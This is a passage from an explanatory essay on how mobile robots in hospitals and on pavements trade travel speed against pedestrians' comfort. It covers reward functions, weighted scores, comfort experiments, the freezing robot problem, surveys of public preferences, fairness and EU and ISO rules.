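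Their remedy is a tolerance. If the team treats crowding differences of up to two seconds as ties, the robot takes the side corridor. But with three or more aims, a tolerance can have odd results. Suppose collision risk comes first, crowding second and time third. One route has the lowest risk, causes 5 seconds of crowding and takes 60 seconds. Another has slightly more risk, within the tolerance, causes 2 seconds of crowding and takes 300 seconds. If the tolerance for crowding is one second, the robot picks the second route, although under a strict order it would have picked the first and saved four minutes.

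*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) ranks feasibility first in navigation, then preferences about how the robot should behave, then progress towards the goal. A path that fails on preferences can't make up for it by being faster. This suits harms that no gain in speed should justify, but it works badly for trivial ones.

The last method is to find the Pareto front, the options that no other option beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. This excludes the route past the lifts, because the side corridor is both faster and less crowded, and keeps the other four. The method assumes only that less time and less crowding are both better, and it leaves the choice to a person. A person can't choose every time a robot meets somebody in a corridor, so the front is more useful for choosing settings in advance. The method may also exclude an option that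 is the best on something nobody measured. For example, the route past the lifts might be the only one that avoids the children's ward.

### A reward that prices five seconds of crowding

Robots that learn by trial and error usually get a weighted sum in the form of a reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used this one, which they took from earlier work:

- reaching the goal earns 1
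- touching a person costs 0.25
- a gap d of less than 0.2 metres costs 0.1 − d/2 at each step
- anything else earns and costs nothing

At a gap of 0.1 metres, the penalty is 0.05 per step. The paper doesn't state how long a step lasts. If it lasts 0.25 seconds, five seconds of crowding at that distance take 20 steps and add up to a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward for reaching the goal. A robot that could reach the goal only by crowding people for longer would score higher by never arriving. Passing at 0.3 metres carries no penalty, regardless of the robot's speed or how many people it passes. The formula also uses only the smallest gap at each step, so the penalty for crowding five people at once is the same as for crowding one.

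These figures ignore discounting, which makes later rewards worth less. Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so for a robot whose preferred speed is 1 metre per second, a reward loses 10 per cent of its value with each second of delay. At the start of a ten-second run, reaching the goal is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and about two seconds of crowding at the beginning would cancel it.

Discounting also leads the robot to give people near its destination less consideration than people near its starting point, which probably no one intended. When the goal is ten seconds away, waiting an extra second reduces the discounted reward by about 0.035, less than the 0.05 penalty for one step at 0.1 metres from a person, so the robot should wait. When the goal is one second away, the same wait reduces the reward by 0.09, so the robot should push past.

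The weights also affect which method scores best. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with pedestrians who reacted to the robot, the collision-avoidance rule ORCA never hit anyone or came within 0.2 metres of them. An earlier learning method, CADRL, hit people in 3 per cent of runs and spent a tenth of its time within that distance. CADRL still received the higher average reward, 0.291 against 0.284, mainly because it reached the goal in 10.8 seconds rather than ORCA's 12.3, but a hospital would almost certainly rank ORCA higher.

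Zhou, Piao and colleagues still used this reward, unchanged, in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025). To compare methods, they also combined five scores using weights they chose: 0.40 for safety, 0.25 for success, 0.15 for comfort, 0.12 for path quality and 0.08 for efficiency. They explain the order of the weights, with safety first, but different weights in the same order could make a different method win.

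Suppose one robot scores 0.98 for success and 0.60 for comfort, while another scores 0.90 and 0.78, and their other scores are the same. With the published weights, the more comfortable robot scores higher overall by 0.007. If the weights for safety, success and comfort become 0.38, 0.30 and 0.12, the weights keep their order, except that comfort now ties with path quality, but the other robot scores higher by 0.002. The result therefore depends on a value judgement by the person setting the weights about how much comfort matters, and no experiment on robots can show that the published comfort weight of 0.15 is correct.

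More detailed rewards involve more such judgements. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), the penalty for entering someone's personal space doubles as the robot goes from standing still to full speed. There is evidence that people dislike fast robots, and this penalty fits it better than Chen and colleagues' formula does, though the factor of two is still a choice. Soualhi and colleagues varied the weight on personal space in simulation. Raising it made the robot keep farther from people, but beyond a certain point the robot refused usable narrow gaps and reached its goal less often. They also warn that a penalty in a reward encourages good behaviour but can't guarantee it.

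### What comfort cost in two experiments

People's ratings show how much speed a robot gives up for comfort. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* reports tests in which 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The robot steered itself using two versions of a social force model, in which the simulated push from a person depended on either distance or projected time to collision. Each volunteer met both versions five times. Hidden operators also steered the robot past half the volunteers at a steady 1.4 metres per second and past the other half at 2.8.

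The researchers had tuned both automatic versions in simulation to maximise the sum of a calculated comfort score and a speed score, with equal weights. These are the averages from the hallway:

| How the robot moved | Speed near the person | Comfort rating (out of 5) | Calculated comfort + speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces based on time | 0.72 m/s | 3.52 | 0.62 + 0.29 = 0.91 |
| Forces based on distance | 1.85 m/s | 2.97 | 0.43 + 0.74 = 1.17 |
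| Human operator, slower | 1.42 m/s | 4.04 | 0.50 + 0.57 = 1.07 |
| Human operator, faster | 2.85 m/s | 3.54 | 0.40 + 1.14 = 1.54 |

The time-based version was significantly more comfortable than the distance-based one, but much slower. The speeds are for the stretch from 5 metres before the robot met the person to 2 metres after. If the person walks at 1.3 metres per second, the time-based version loses about two seconds more per encounter, or a little over six minutes a day for a robot that meets 200 people. Many hospitals would accept that delay for a comfort rating half a point higher.

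The time-based version came last by the equal-weight sum, though, and the robot that an operator drove at 2.8 metres per second came first. Because such a sum could reward extreme behaviour, such as driving straight on at full speed and leaving the person to dodge, the researchers required a comfort score above 0.65 and a speed score above 0.4 during tuning. Both versions met these minimums in simulation, but in the hallway the distance-based version missed the comfort minimum and the time-based version missed both. A limit that holds in simulation therefore needs checking again with real people.

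The slower human-steered robot was both faster and more comfortable than the time-based version, so the time-based version wasn't on the Pareto front. The difference in comfort was only just significant (p = 0.05) among the 16 people who compared them. Volunteers also rated the human-steered robot much smoother, at 4.43 out of 5 against 3.51. Part of the apparent trade-off between comfort and speed may therefore come from jerky software, which better engineering could fix.

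Ratings can also rise with no significant change in travel time, as in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*. Twelve graduate students walked towards a robotic wheelchair in 252 trials, sometimes while texting. One navigation method reacted only to obstacles. Another predicted where people would walk and kept a margin of 0.5 metres around that path. The new method also used a camera to judge whether a person was texting, and kept 0.5 metres from those who were and 0.3 metres from everyone else.

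The robot's average travel times with the three methods were 16.8, 17.0 and 16.9 seconds. If the trials were independent, these times are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.6 seconds in either direction, which is still small. Smoothness ratings rose from 3.96 out of 7 with the simplest method to 4.14 with prediction and 4.89 with the new method (p = 0.003), and predictability rose from 3.69 to 4.01 and 4.48 (p = 0.034). Comfort rose from 4.24 to 4.82 and safety from 4.60 to 5.07. The researchers describe the new method's ratings as significantly higher on every question, but they report test results only for smoothness and predictability.

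Moving a little further aside for distracted people adds almost no travel time in a corridor 3 metres wide, but it would add more in a narrow one. The method also requires the robot to watch everyone more closely, a drawback that travel time doesn't measure. The robot has to film people and analyse their posture to decide who is texting.

### When caution gets in the way

A robot can also be so careful that it stops. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner determines that "all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot halts or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

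This can happen even when every calculation is correct. A planner predicts where each person might be over the next few seconds, and the further ahead it looks, the larger the area each person might occupy. In a crowd, these areas soon cover the whole floor. Better prediction alone doesn't solve the problem, because many of the gaps people use in a crowd exist only because someone moves over. *Frozone* (2020) describes early work showing that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where people will walk, unless its software also accounts for people and robots making room for each other.

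Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that robots become overcautious well before they freeze. They cite experiments by Trautman, Ma and colleagues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, which included 488 runs. Robots froze completely only at about 0.55 people per square metre, but in related experiments performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55. Sun and colleagues also describe a robot and a pedestrian reaching a doorway wide enough for both. The robot assumes that the person won't move over, so it dodges unnecessarily. They warn that such overcaution can disrupt pedestrian flow.

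Suppose 30 people a minute walk through a hospital doorway. A robot that drives through in three seconds delays one or two of them, while one that stops in the doorway for 20 seconds to wait for a clear path delays about ten. The stopped robot may still get an excellent score for speed and time to collision. People gave low ratings to the robot that stopped like this at RESONATE's narrow turn.

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that designers can teach a robot to freeze by setting large penalties for collisions, and adds a gentler penalty that starts before a collision is close. A team should also penalize the robot for the time it makes people wait, so that blocking a doorway carries a penalty too.

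A robot that relies on people to step aside makes them do some of the work of avoiding a collision, and not everyone can step aside. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to expect a small sidestep only from people who have seen it and can move easily, and to do all the avoiding for everyone else. If it can't tell which group someone is in, it should wait where it leaves the path clear.

### Setting the exchange rate

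If a weight is a value judgement, the people affected should have a say in it. One way to ask them is a stated-choice survey, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. A hospital could ask visitors to choose between these two:

- supplies arrive in two minutes, and the robot passes six waiting patients closely
- supplies arrive in four minutes, and the robot passes nobody closely

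By varying the numbers across many such questions, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Suppose the answers fit this formula:

value = −0.3 × minutes − 0.15 × close passes

Dividing 0.15 by 0.3 gives 0.5, so on average people would accept half a minute's delay to avoid one close pass. The faster option above has a value of −1.5 and the slower one −1.2. In the usual statistical model, the share choosing the faster option is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.3), or 43 per cent. On average, people prefer the slower delivery, but a large minority would choose the faster one, and the hospital should find out who they are. If the minority are mostly nurses waiting for supplies and the majority mostly patients in the waiting area, the two groups have conflicting interests, and averaging their answers won't resolve the conflict.

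Surveys also ask about imagined encounters. In Hauser and colleagues' study, online viewers' answers poorly predicted what people did at a real door. It is better to survey people who have just met the robot at the distances in question. It is also better to ask about delay than money, because richer people can pay more to avoid the same fright.

Urgency can justify a lower w. With w at 10, the supply robot carries clean linen by the side corridor. If it is carrying blood for a patient who is bleeding, the hospital might set w at 2, and the robot would then go straight across the waiting area, which saves a minute but adds 18 seconds of crowding. A learned score such as SN26 can allow for urgency, but people still have to decide what counts as urgent, and those people should be clinical staff. The hospital should publish how many trips are labeled as emergencies, because a company paid per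 delivery has a reason to label all of them that way. Even in an emergency, the robot shouldn't come up silently behind someone, since it can sound a warning as it hurries.

Consent also matters. A man who asks his delivery robot to hurry accepts the discomfort for himself, but the people on the pavement haven't agreed to it. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that turns a user's spoken wishes into weights on efficiency, speed and distance from people. This would be useful in the user's own home, but in a shared corridor the user could speed up the robot and make other people uncomfortable. The robot should therefore follow such wishes only within limits that protect bystanders.

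A sign at a hospital entrance can let people know that robots are in use, but someone visiting a dying relative can't choose another hospital. Employees may agree to work around robots because they need the job. A sensible approach is to weigh discomfort against the task for people who have chosen the robot and can stop it, and to set firm limits on discomfort for everyone else.

### Who gains and who pays

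A weighted sum adds up effects on different people as if they all happened to one person. Suppose a fleet makes 100 deliveries a day, and each saves the operator £2. Each day, 600 pedestrians step aside, which the city values at 5p each, and one wheelchair user has to turn back, which it values at £10. The operator gains £200, the harm to the others is valued at £40, and the total is £160 in favour of the robots. But the pedestrians and the wheelchair user get none of the £200. If the wheelchair user lives on the route, she may have to turn back every day for as long as the service runs.

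The total of gains and losses can still help a city decide whether to allow robots at all. It doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, so the city should list gains and losses separately for operators, customers, passers-by and disabled people. It could then require the operator to reroute the robots, pay for wider dropped kerbs or run fewer robots at busy times.

Average discomfort can also hide a few severe frights, as average questionnaire scores can. Suppose two planners each guide robots past 10,000 people a day. The first causes 1,000 people a discomfort of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the second causes 100 people a discomfort of 10, and nobody else feels any. The average is 0.1 for both, so a comparison using average discomfort and delivery speed would favor the faster planner, even if it is the one that terrifies 100 people a day.

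The city could square each score before adding them up, giving totals of 1,000 for the first planner and 10,000 for the second. Squaring makes one severe fright count as much as 100 mild ones, and cubing would make it count as much as 1,000. The choice of exponent is another value judgement, but at least it is visible.

A separate limit on severe frights is easier to explain. A city might allow a severe fright in no more than one in 10,000 passes, however many deliveries the robots make. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet meets this limit, the city would have to ask people about roughly 30,000 passes and find no severe frights. Within that limit, the city can use a weighted sum to balance small delays against mild unease.

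### What law and standards require

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Its ergonomics rules require manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible. An operator is someone who runs, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so these rules don't cover a patient whom a robot passes in a corridor.

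Under the regulation's requirements on moving parts, manufacturers must also take account of psychological stress that interaction with a machine may cause, including where people and machines share a space without working together. A hospital corridor or an airport hall fits that description quite well. But the regulation doesn't specify a distance, speed or questionnaire score at which stress becomes excessive.

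The regulation's standard is the state of the art, meaning what good engineering can currently achieve. "The minimum possible" therefore does not give reducing stress strict priority over the robot's task, which would favour switching the robot off. A manufacturer whose robot frightens people more than a comparable robot does would have to justify the difference, so it is useful to test rival robots in the same corridor.

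ISO 13482 is a voluntary international safety standard. The 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. The hazards to assess include mental stress and people's failure to notice a robot, so the standard nearly covers the problem in Macau, but a delivery robot on a pavement falls outside those three types. The revision covers service robots in general, so buyers need to know which edition a certificate refers to.

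The ISO 4448 series covers robots in public areas such as pavements. Part 1, a technical report from 2024, gives an overview and sets no requirements, so a company can't cite compliance with it as proof that its robot is considerate. A city that wants a binding limit on blocked pavements or severe frights has to write one into its permits, with a number, a method of measurement and a consequence for exceeding it.
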